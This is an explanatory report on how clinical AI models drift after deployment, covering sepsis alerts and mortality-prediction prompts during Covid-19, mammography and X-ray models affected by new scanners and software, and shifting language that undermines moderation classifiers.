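| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

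Wong, Cao and colleagues compare hospital data from three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%, so the alert rate more than doubled. On a ward with 30 patients, that means about six alerts a day instead of three. Two weeks later, the hospitals had 58% more alerts than before the pandemic.

The alert rate can rise simply because healthier patients leave. If the 3,525 patients missing from the later count had never set off an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, and the rate would have risen from 9.4% to 14.4%. But it reached 20.5%. The drop in patients therefore accounts for at most 5 of the 11 percentage points, and the other 6 come from 410 additional alerts a day.

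That 410 is a minimum, because some of the missing patients would have set off alerts. If they had done so at the same rate as everyone else, the 6,634 who remained would have produced only 622 alerts a day, and 741 of the 1,363 would be new. The true number is probably closer to 410 than to 741, because patients admitted for planned operations tend to be healthier than other inpatients.

The weekly figures support this split. From the week before the first case to two weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by a third while alerts rose by 17%. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by 5% but alerts rose by 44%. The drop in patient numbers can't explain that later rise, so either the hospitals were treating different kinds of patients or the same kinds of patients were scoring higher.

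The alert rate generally rose at the larger hospitals, but the smaller ones were more mixed, so a hospital could not have worked out its own increase from the averages or the national news. Epic declined to comment on the findings, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*.

For the nurses, it made no difference which patients had caused the increase. They had twice as many alerts per patient at a time when Covid-19 was already taking up their attention. (Online platforms had a staffing problem in the same weeks, when they lost many of their human reviewers.)

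### Were the extra alerts wrong?

Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts "spurious" and attribute them to the pandemic, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Epic had trained the model on pre-pandemic patients, for whom a fever was a fairly good reason to suspect a bacterial infection. In April 2020 many patients had a fever because of a virus, but a model with fixed weights gives a fever the same number of points whatever the cause.

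The mechanism is plausible, but Finlayson and colleagues give no figures for it. They also blame changes in patients' demographic characteristics and do not separate the two explanations.

Wong, Cao and colleagues are more cautious, although Singh was an author of both papers. They write that cancelled operations and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher alert rate. More than a quarter of patients admitted with Covid-19 in the first wave went on to intensive care or died, so a model that gave these patients high scores was detecting a real risk.

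*Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning* (Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues, 2022) uses terms for different kinds of shift that help separate the two explanations. If X is a patient's measurements and Y is the outcome, sepsis, a *covariate shift* is a change in P(X), meaning that some measurements become more common. A *concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same measurements now go with a different chance of sepsis.

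If fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis, that was a concept shift, and a smaller share of the alerts would have been correct. If patients were just sicker, that was a covariate shift, and more of them would have crossed the alert threshold, but alerts would have been about as reliable as before. Comparing the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that were correct) before and after the first Covid-19 case would help distinguish the two. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, so their alert counts fit either explanation.

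A rough calculation suggests that more sepsis alone cannot explain the increase in alerts if the model worked as before. At Michigan's pre-pandemic sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%, the alert rate could rise from 18% to at most 33%, even if every patient had sepsis. That is less than double, while the daily rate in the 24 hospitals more than doubled. Shares of stays and shares of days are not strictly comparable, but unless the model had suddenly become much better at catching sepsis, many more patients without it must have been triggering alerts. These could have been feverish patients with a virus or patients who were very ill with something else.

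Kamran and colleagues' data from Michigan ran to December 2020, yet their AUROC for scores calculated before sepsis began almost matched the one from the 2021 study, whose data ended before the pandemic. These results show no sign that the model's ranking collapsed. But most of the Michigan data came from before March 2020, and an average over 27 months could easily hide a few weeks of poor performance.

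The dispute is partly about what counts as a true alert. A patient with severe Covid-19 can meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert might be correct by definition and still be no use to the nurse. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial sepsis, for which the urgent treatment is antibiotics. Antibiotics don't work against the virus that causes Covid-19.

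"Spurious" is therefore a stronger word than the evidence supports. Pausing the alerts was still defensible, because nurses could not keep up with them and Finlayson and colleagues list temporary deactivation as a possible response to an unexpected event such as a new disease.

They also list retraining, but it would probably have come too late. Rahmani and colleagues, who worked for the software company Dascena, simulated several kinds of shift using records of 112,972 encounters at four hospitals. In their pandemic scenario, a sepsis model left unchanged ended with an AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.868 for a retrained one. They concluded that retraining every couple of months, or after several thousand patients, would probably be enough. Their simulation used Dascena's models, not Epic's. But the alert rate in the 24 hospitals had doubled within about three weeks of the first case, well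 before a two-monthly update would have been due.

### Cancer patients who skipped their blood tests

Since January 2019, the University of Pennsylvania Health System has used a model to remind cancer doctors to talk with patients about their wishes for treatment and the end of life. On the Thursday before an appointment, the software estimates the patient's risk of dying within 180 days, using age, other illnesses and laboratory results from the previous six months. If the risk reaches 10%, the doctor gets a prompt. In an earlier test on live patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.89.

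In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined the algorithm's scores from 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020. They treated March to May 2020 as a transition period and compared the months before it with the months after.

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments above the 10% threshold | 35.0% | 28.2% |
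| Average predicted risk of death | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Observed deaths within six months | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Sensitivity | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Appointments with no recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Telemedicine appointments | 0.01% | 26.4% |

Before the pandemic, the model missed 41 of every 100 patients who died within 180 days, and afterwards it missed 58. Doctors also got about a fifth fewer prompts, with no warning that the model was missing more patients.

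Missing laboratory tests were part of the cause. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 14.0% at appointments with recent tests and 1.5% at those without. The middle half of the scores without tests lay between 1.2% and 1.4%, so the model rated almost everyone without recent tests as low risk. That was probably reasonable in 2019, because doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. In 2020, patients also missed tests because they were staying at home.

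The extra missing tests account for about two-fifths of the drop in average predicted risk, from 13.2% before the pandemic to 11.0%. If 24.1% of appointments before the pandemic had lacked tests, instead of 17.7%, the average would have been about 12.3%. Most of the rest of the drop came from lower scores among patients who did have tests. Telemedicine itself seems to have mattered less, since the average predicted risk was 10.3% at remote appointments and 11.2% at those in person.

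Lowering the threshold would have been a poor remedy. A threshold of 5% instead of 10% would have produced more prompts for patients with recent tests, but almost none for patients without them, who nearly all scored below 2%. A threshold low enough to include those patients would have prompted doctors about practically everyone.

The fall in sensitivity from 58.8% to 42.3% may overstate the harm. Parikh and colleagues compared patients who appeared in only one of the two periods, using each patient's first appointment in that period. Many patients in the earlier group were probably already in treatment when the data began in January 2019 and had plenty of results on file. Patients who first appeared in the second half of 2020 were more likely to be new, with thinner records, and would have been harder to score even in a normal year. When the researchers used a random appointment for each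 patient instead, the drop in sensitivity was smaller but still large, from 71.5% to 59.8%.

The published version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), describes a "substantial and sustained decline" in identifying high-risk patients, yet finds no marked decline in calibration or overall discrimination. These results can all be true because, if most scores fall together, fewer patients reach the 10% threshold but AUROC barely changes. In the table, average predicted risk was 1.8 times the observed death rate before the pandemic and 1.7 times afterwards. Calibration may have looked stable because the model overstated risk by about the same factor throughout. A hospital that tracked only AUROC and calibration would have seen little sign of the decline in identifying high-risk patients.

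Penn found the problem in a routine check, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. Parikh told the reporter that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one. The article says the tool became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, but that number looks like the fall in the share of appointments above the threshold, from 35.0% to 28.2%. That share does not measure accuracy, and sensitivity fell by more than twice as much.

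Parikh and colleagues recommended that hospitals consider retraining such models. By then the scores at Penn had begun to recover, presumably because patients were returning to routine care. From June 2020, the share of appointments above the threshold rose by about 0.8 percentage points a month.

### A threshold that always flags one in ten

The US Veterans Health Administration ranks patients by risk, which avoids swings in the number it flags. Its Care Assessment Needs score estimates the chance that a veteran will die or be hospitalized within 90 days. The estimates are converted into percentiles, and several of the agency's offices treat everyone at or above the 90th percentile as high-risk. This threshold flags about a tenth of the veterans, however sick or healthy they are that year.

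Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tested how well that threshold performed over time in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. The model was in live use from January 2019, but they recalculated the scores from old records, using one score per veteran each December. The table uses their counts for about 5.5 million veterans a year.

| Scores from December | Veterans flagged | Died or went into hospital within 90 days | Sensitivity | PPV |
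|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 10% | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 10% | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% |

The number of flagged veterans barely changed, so no one could have noticed a problem from it, but PPV fell by almost a quarter in two years. Since the escalation rate is fixed at 10%, the earlier formula becomes PPV = prevalence × sensitivity ÷ 0.10. Sensitivity was about the same in 2018 and 2020, while prevalence also fell by almost a quarter, so lower prevalence explains almost all of the decline. The model still found about half of the cases, but because there were fewer cases, healthier veterans made up more of the list.

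Kolla and colleagues identified 19 inputs whose values had shifted, including clinic visits, telehealth use and blood tests. When they retrained the model without those inputs, its performance declined as much as the original's, probably because the outcome itself had become rarer, which removing inputs can't fix.

A rarer outcome does not mean that veterans were healthier, because some who would normally have gone into hospital may have stayed at home to avoid infection. If they survived the 90 days, they count as false positives even if the model was right about how ill they were.

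Kolla and colleagues link much of the decline to the pandemic, but the timing fits only partly. PPV fell most between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, so most of them came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. Between the 2019 and 2020 scores, PPV fell by another 1.4 percentage points, adding about 7,100 false positives. Sensitivity fell by 2.2 points over the same year, but the confidence interval includes no change.

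AUROC stayed stable here too, although the predictions became less well calibrated for the veterans at highest risk. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a similar pattern in a test on one hospital's old surgical records. About 1% of patients died in hospital after an operation. In the first wave, the models' trade-off between PPV and sensitivity worsened drastically, while AUROC hardly changed for one type of model. When deaths are that rare, a small loss of specificity can add far more false alerts than there are true ones but makes little difference to AUROC.

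The decline also made one of the veterans' agency's measures of care less reliable. Several offices track how many high-risk veterans have a palliative care visit, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. The share barely changed, from 2.9% for the 2018 scores to 2.8% for the 2020 scores, but among the flagged veterans who had such a visit, the proportion who neither died nor went into hospital within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

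## Image-reading models and new scanners, software and clinics

A model that reads X-rays can fail when it moves between hospitals, even though, unlike a sepsis model, it does not depend on billing codes or on which blood tests a doctor ordered. The scanner, its software and the way a technician positions the patient all affect the image, and the model may respond to these effects as well as to the disease. A threshold that works on one scanner can then fail on another one nearby, or on the same scanner after an upgrade.

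### Models that recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They set aside some of those images for testing and added others from a network of hospitals in Indiana, for a total of 158,323 X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

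| Trained on | AUROC on new images from the same source | AUROC at the other training hospital | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals loses most of its large apparent advantage over the other two when each hospital's images are scored separately. Its AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images, about the same as the single-hospital models.

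The AUROC of 0.931 comes from pooling the two datasets. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a random case above a random non-case. In the pooled data, about 73% of these pairs match a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a non-case from the NIH, so a model can rank them correctly from the hospital alone. Zech and colleagues checked this by ranking the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUROC of 0.861.

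The researchers trained a neural network to identify which of the two hospitals an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each. Its clues included the labels that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A model trained with a roughly tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals did better on new images from those hospitals than a model trained on equal rates, but the gain did not carry over to images from Indiana.

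The drops in Indiana for the two single-hospital models could be chance, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The tests were also easier than real use in one respect, because Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set so that the model would catch 95% of the pneumonia cases. A hospital that installs a model usually has to start with a threshold chosen elsewhere. When they compared predicted and actual risk across hospitals, the calibration slope, which should be 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4, so a threshold carried from one hospital to another would probably have flagged far too many patients or far too few.

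A model for hip fractures learned a similar shortcut. According to the supplement by Finlayson and colleagues, it relied heavily on the scanner's brand and model and the date of the order, although its only input was the X-ray. When researchers compared patients whose images matched on these details, the model's accuracy dropped significantly. A hospital may use some scanners mostly for people who have just had a fall. The scanner would then be a useful clue until the hospital replaced it or sent different patients to it.

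Clinics can change an image without buying new equipment. The same supplement describes a commercial melanoma model whose specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the surgical marker staff used on the skin around the lesion. It also describes a system for diagnosing cataracts that was over 98% accurate in a pilot study but under 89% accurate in a trial at several Chinese hospitals.

### A mammography model on an unfamiliar machine

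Breast screening shows more clearly what happens to the threshold. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Clinics in the Grampian region of Scotland recalled 5.0% of screened women for more tests between April 2016 and March 2019.

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran Mia, a commercial model from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on the region's mammograms from those years. Mia gives each set of mammograms a score from 0 to 1. At Kheiron's preset recall threshold of 0.1117, it would have recommended recall for 48.3% of the 45,444 women in the test set.

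Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its scores were too high for the preset threshold. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several machines, including an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. No one had evaluated Mia on the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions, which Grampian used.

Kheiron then used a separate set of 16,204 local screens, including 200 confirmed cancers, to choose a new threshold of 0.2938. The researchers also looked at recall rates month by month and found that the rate had jumped on four of the five machines, each time on a different date. The image files showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the mammography machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old software, and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new.

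Kheiron had not updated Mia during this period. The jumps came on different dates, so a change in the women attending screening is unlikely to explain them. The upgrade also made little difference to the human readers. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

The upgrade included several enhancements that may have changed how the images looked. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a small visual change is enough to affect a model's results. The researchers trained their own mammography model, fixed its threshold, and then sharpened the images from one scanner to imitate a software update. This immediately caused a large change in the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

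Kheiron finally set two thresholds for Grampian, 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. The table compares them with the preset threshold and the first human reader.

| | Recall rate | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 52.1% | 1.4% |
| Mia, two new thresholds | 13.0% | 277 | 87.6% | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 95.2% | 10.7% |

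With the new thresholds, the model would have missed 21 more cancers than with the preset one but raised 16,012 fewer false alarms, or about 760 fewer for each extra cancer missed. Few screening services would reject that trade-off. However, 13.0% is still above the 9% limit that British standards set for a whole screening service.

The test used old images, so Mia's recommendations affected no one's care. Kheiron recommends combining Mia with human readers, so a clinic using it in Grampian would have sent the extra cases to arbitration instead of calling back half the women. Readers would have had to settle disagreements over nearly half of all mammograms.

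Routine screening had found all 303 cancers, so on these Mia could at best equal the two human readers and their arbitrator. To see what it might add, the researchers looked at interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. With the new thresholds, Mia flagged 47 of 138. This was better than chance, since flagging 13% of women at random would have caught about 18. But readers who re-examined the old mammograms could see no lesion for at least 17 of the 47 women, so calling those women back might not have led to a diagnosis.

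Resetting a threshold after an upgrade takes time because cancer is rare in screening. Few of the available cancer cases had images made with the new software, so the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 more. At Grampian's rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women screened, finding 35 takes about 4,400 screens, which is nearly three months' work for the whole region.

### Live use in Aberdeen and a silent run in London

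The same service, based in Aberdeen, used a later version of Mia during routine screening between February and October 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia first. Time and governance constraints made that impossible, so the service used thresholds derived from its older mammograms. It also paused all changes to its mammography machines until the study ended.

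The main threshold still worked fairly well. Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of 10,889 women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier test. The machines' change to software version 1.10 may explain the increase, but monthly rates in the earlier data had varied by more than that under a single version.

Readers reviewed the mammograms of the 1,345 women whom Mia had flagged after routine reading cleared them. They called back 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, or one for about every 122 extra reviews. Of these reviews, 63% took no more than 30 seconds. Readers often dismissed a flag because the same feature appeared on an earlier mammogram, which Mia could not take into account. In this arrangement, setting the threshold slightly too low added little work.

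A fault elsewhere in the system had a larger effect. An old coding error logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible for the study, never reached Mia. Two human readers still checked these images as usual. At the rate seen in the other women, Mia would have helped find four or five more cancers in this group. A hospital that tracked only Mia's recall rate would have missed the fault, because that rate excludes women whose images Mia never received.

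*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run of a Google model at 12 London screening sites in 2023. The researchers had chosen the model's threshold using mammograms from 2016. After about two weeks, they saw that its recall rate was well above target at both of the services that ran the sites, so they raised the threshold.

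| | Model, first threshold | Model, second threshold | First human reader, both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 6.7% | 3.8%, then 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 10.0% | 5.3%, then 4.7% |

The model's AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98 both in the silent run and on the old images. The silent run exposed the bad threshold within weeks, but it included too few cancers to measure sensitivity well. At the cancer rate found in the whole run, only about 29 of the 3,678 women in the first period would have had cancer. Recall rates also varied widely from week to week, and Kelly and colleagues warn that this makes drift hard to detect in screening.

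Tests of Google's model on older mammograms included images from the two Hologic machines involved in the Scottish case. The model recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. Two companies' models therefore flagged too many women on the newer machine, although the gap between machines was much smaller for Google's. This suggests that something in the newer machine's images affects more than one model, though the women screened on each machine may also have differed.

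The work that a threshold creates also depends on the clinic's arbitration rules. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's model on old cases from about 23,000 women at each of two London centres, with readers arbitrating as they normally would. At the first centre, which arbitrates only disagreements, replacing the second reader with the model raised the number of arbitrations by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At the second, which arbitrates every case that either reader wants to recall, the number rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125.

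Some of the extra flags were correct but did not help the patient. Readers overruled the model on 93 women who had cancer or would later develop it. A lower threshold would have flagged more such women, but this would have helped them only if readers had acted on the flags.

### Three machines in St. Gallen

The unfamiliar images scored too high in Scotland and London, but too low on one machine in Switzerland. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial model, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from the screening programme in the canton of St. Gallen, taken in 2022 and 2023 on three kinds of machine. The model's maker, iCAD, had licensed it for all three.

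The researchers first chose one threshold for all the machines, a score of 23 out of 100, and then a separate one for each.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found by screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
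| Separate threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at separate threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at separate threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

With the common threshold, the model flagged 18.6% of all mammograms. With separate thresholds, it flagged 12.7%, about 1,300 fewer mammograms, and caught 111 of the 130 cancers instead of 109. It caught four more cancers on the Philips machine but two fewer on the Siemens.

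The Philips machine was missing a third of the cancers, but a manager who looked only at the number of flags would have thought it was doing best. Its flag rate of 5.0% was the only one below the 6.3% rate at which human readers across the programme referred cases for discussion. This is the same silent failure as in the invented hospital, and an average across the three machines would have made it even harder to see.

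Lowering the Philips threshold helped, but the model still missed 8 of the 35 cancers on that machine, while human readers had missed only 2. In Grampian, the scores had mostly moved up together, so a new threshold could fix much of the problem. On the Philips machine, the model also seems to have been worse at separating cancers from healthy breasts. Blum and colleagues suggest that its training data included too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. They conclude that a programme may have to stop using a model on some devices.

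The exact thresholds are less reliable than the general pattern. The researchers chose and tested them on the same mammograms, which makes the results look better. The sample of 35 cancers was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the Philips sensitivity at the common threshold runs from 47.8% to 80.9%. They chose thresholds using the Youden index, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a kind of statistical rule that Van Calster and colleagues warn against. But the difference in scores between machines remained after they adjusted for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery.

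Separate thresholds could themselves cause errors, because radiologists in the programme read mammograms from several machines. A score of 20 would be above the threshold on the Philips machine and well below it on the Siemens, so a reader who forgot which machine an image came from could dismiss a cancer.

### Steady results on four makers' machines

The largest of these studies seems to contradict the others. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, ran Mia on 275,900 old cases from England and Hungary, imaged on machines by Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto. Replacing the second human reader with Mia gave results at least as good as the original readings, within a 10% margin, for every maker and on every main screening measure.

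This study tested Mia 2.0. The Scottish researchers tested version 2.0.1, which is almost the same, and took their preset threshold from an earlier report of this study. Yet Mia's specificity was 89.2% to 89.9% at the three English centres and about 52% in Grampian.

Local preparation may be part of the reason. Kheiron set the thresholds beforehand using patients who were not in the study, but the paper does not report where those patients came from. If some came from the same hospitals, the thresholds already suited the machines there. Either way, Mia had been trained on images from all four makers. The study shows that Mia could handle familiar makers' machines with one set of preset thresholds. Grampian's machines also came from a familiar maker, Hologic, but no one had tested Mia on that model, and grouping machines by maker hid the difference.

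The way the study combined Mia with human readers would also have hidden a bad threshold. If Mia disagreed with the first reader, the researchers used the human readers' original decision. Suppose Mia had flagged half of all women, as it did in Grampian. Nearly all the extra flags would have been disagreements, the original human decisions would have overruled most of them, and the final recall rate would have looked normal. The problem would have shown up in the share of cases needing arbitration. In the study, that share rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked for Kheiron, expect the time saved on second readings to outweigh this increase.

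The experiment by Roschewitz and colleagues, who include some of the same people, supports the view that preparation matters. They set their model's threshold on Hologic images, then applied it to images from the other three makers. AUROC held up, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially each time. The worst result was on IMS Giotto images, where sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.30. Matching the distribution of scores to the Hologic distribution raised the sum to 1.65.

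However, models sometimes get worse at ranking cases when they move to a new site. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a benchmark of five kinds of model in four countries, found that AUROC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when a model was tested on mammograms from a new source. Changing the threshold can't make up for a loss that large. These were research models, so the result doesn't show that commercial products would do as badly.

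Buyers therefore need to know which version of a model researchers tested, and on which machines, but that information is often missing. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, notes that several studies did not report the version. It also warns that both the version and its calibration will change during a screening contract.

### Photographs too poor to grade

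In eye screening, a patient can meet the threshold for referral without any sign of disease. Clinics photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to look for retinopathy, damage that can lead to blindness. A person or a program must first decide whether each photograph is clear enough to grade. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* explains that clinics typically refer patients with ungradable photographs to a specialist, because about half of these patients have a significant eye problem.

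The quality check therefore acts as a second threshold, and its effect on the number of referrals can exceed that of the first. If *u* is the share of patients with ungradable photographs and *r* is the share of the rest whom the clinic refers for suspected disease, then:

referral rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *r*

Human graders in that study disagreed widely about quality, rejecting between 3% and 27% of the photographs. If *r* is 5%, a grader who rejects 3% would send 7.9% of patients to the eye clinic in total, while one who rejects 27% would send 30.7% of the same patients, almost four times as many.

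*Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* covers 3,520 patients at ten primary care centres. Photographs were ungradable in 11.6% of cases, and 2.3% of patients had sight-threatening retinopathy. If the centres had referred both groups to a specialist, most of the referrals would have been due to ungradable photographs.

The number of photographs that fail a quality check depends partly on the camera, and a national programme may use many kinds. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared a Google model with the human graders of Thailand's national screening programme. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, which draws on patients from the Thai programme, lists seven camera models with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. A quality check that suits the best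 of these cameras could reject many photographs from the worst. The extra referrals would then come mainly from the clinics with the oldest equipment, whose patients may also have the longest journey to a specialist.

A less strict image-quality check would reduce referrals, but the model would then grade photographs in which disease may be invisible, and some patients would be wrongly told they don't have the disease. Better cameras and better-trained photographers avoid that trade-off, though a health service has to pay for them.

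### Triage and other live tools in radiology

Some hospitals use models to find bleeding in head scans, so that a radiologist can read the urgent ones first. If such a model became less sensitive after a scanner upgrade, staff might not notice, because the radiologist would still read every scan. A patient whose bleed the model had missed would wait longer.

A model's accuracy is hard to measure in live use. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes the approved radiology models in clinical use as black boxes, whose inner workings hospitals cannot inspect. Checking their accuracy requires someone to label scans, which takes so much work that most evaluations cover only a small sample. The paper proposes a second system that runs alongside the model and estimates, without labels, how far to trust each result. The researchers demonstrated it on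 two models that detect bleeding inside the skull, one of them approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

A hospital that owns its model has more options, including retraining it. At Oslo University Hospital, researchers ran VIOLA-AI, their own model for detecting bleeding inside the skull, in clinical settings for three months. Radiologists reviewed its results soon after each scan, and the team used their corrections to retrain it. The model improved, according to *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025). This shows that a hospital can collect labels while using a model, but radiologists must keep finding time for the reviews.

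Most monitoring is less organised. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes it as often manual and reactive, relying on informal complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts of live monitoring, covering 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built for itself. The algorithms measure organs, outline blood vessels or clean up images, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. They don't triage patients, but they depend on the same scanners and image files as a triage tool would.

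Two of the clinic's algorithms stopped running, though neither model was at fault. The clinic's software reads labels in each image file to decide which algorithm to send it to. When staff changed the description of one type of MRI scan, the labels no longer matched, and the algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain received no images. The other algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving images after a change in the clinic's technical systems. In both cases, the team was alerted when a weekly count of runs dropped to zero. If these had been triage tools, a count of urgent alerts would also have dropped to zero, but staff could have mistaken that for a week without emergencies.

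New scanners caused an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck to crash more and more often during 2024. Specialists needed a median of 19 minutes to finish the job when the algorithm worked, but 44 when it crashed and they had to start from scratch. They reported the crashes one by one, and each looked like a separate problem. The team didn't see until the annual review that most came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which can produce larger images with thinner slices than the algorithm was built to handle.

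Not every image from those scanners caused a crash, so the team blocked only images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than half a millimetre, rather than excluding the scanners entirely. They also began work on a new model. Until it is ready, specialists have to outline the arteries in the blocked scans by hand, but they no longer wait for an algorithm that often ran for more than an hour before it failed.

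## Moderation classifiers and language that changes

A software upgrade changed the Scottish mammograms without anyone trying to fool the model. On a platform, people often change their language because they know or suspect that software is scoring it. News and slang also change the language people use, even when no one is trying to avoid a filter.

### Why a new coded word goes unnoticed

The simplest text classifiers count words. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) built classifiers of this kind for a German newspaper's comments, using only the 3,000 most common words and two-word phrases in the data. If someone coins an insult after training, such a classifier ignores it and scores the rest of the comment. Larger models break an unfamiliar word into fragments and process them together with the surrounding words, so they may capture its rough meaning. But if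 those surrounding words are harmless, the score will probably stay low.

Suppose a platform sends posts to reviewers when they score 0.6 or more. A post with a well-known slur scores 0.9. The same post with a new code word instead scores 0.2, so it stays up and no reviewer sees it. Reviewers' decisions often become training data for the next version of the classifier, so that version gets no examples of the new word either. Someone has to report the post, or come across it in a random sample, before the platform can learn what the word means.

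Lowering the threshold would do little good, because a hateful post made of ordinary words gets about the same score as millions of harmless ones. A lower threshold would not have helped the cancer patients at Penn who had no recent blood tests, for the same reason.

Old words can also acquire new meanings. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that is now also a British political insult. In the terms used for the pandemic, a newly coined word is a covariate shift, while "gammon" is a concept shift, because the same word now has a different chance of being abusive. Some words keep both meanings at once. *Coded term discovery for online hate speech detection* (2024) discusses a post about "the globalists" in which nothing but one swear word would raise an alarm, although informed readers recognise the post as old antisemitic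 propaganda.

### Why harmless posts can score high

A classifier learns which words turn up in abusive posts, including the names of the groups that people abuse. *Lost in Moderation* found that in HateXplain, a widely used dataset, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups were labelled "hate speech". A model trained on such data can learn to treat the word itself as a warning sign, because it is strongly correlated with the label.

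Dialect causes similar errors. For *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020) trained research classifiers on two sets of tweets. The classifiers assigned labels such as racism, hate or offensive language to tweets written in African-American English more often than to tweets in standard American English. The bias fell significantly when the researchers gave less weight to training examples whose phrases were closely tied to one label.

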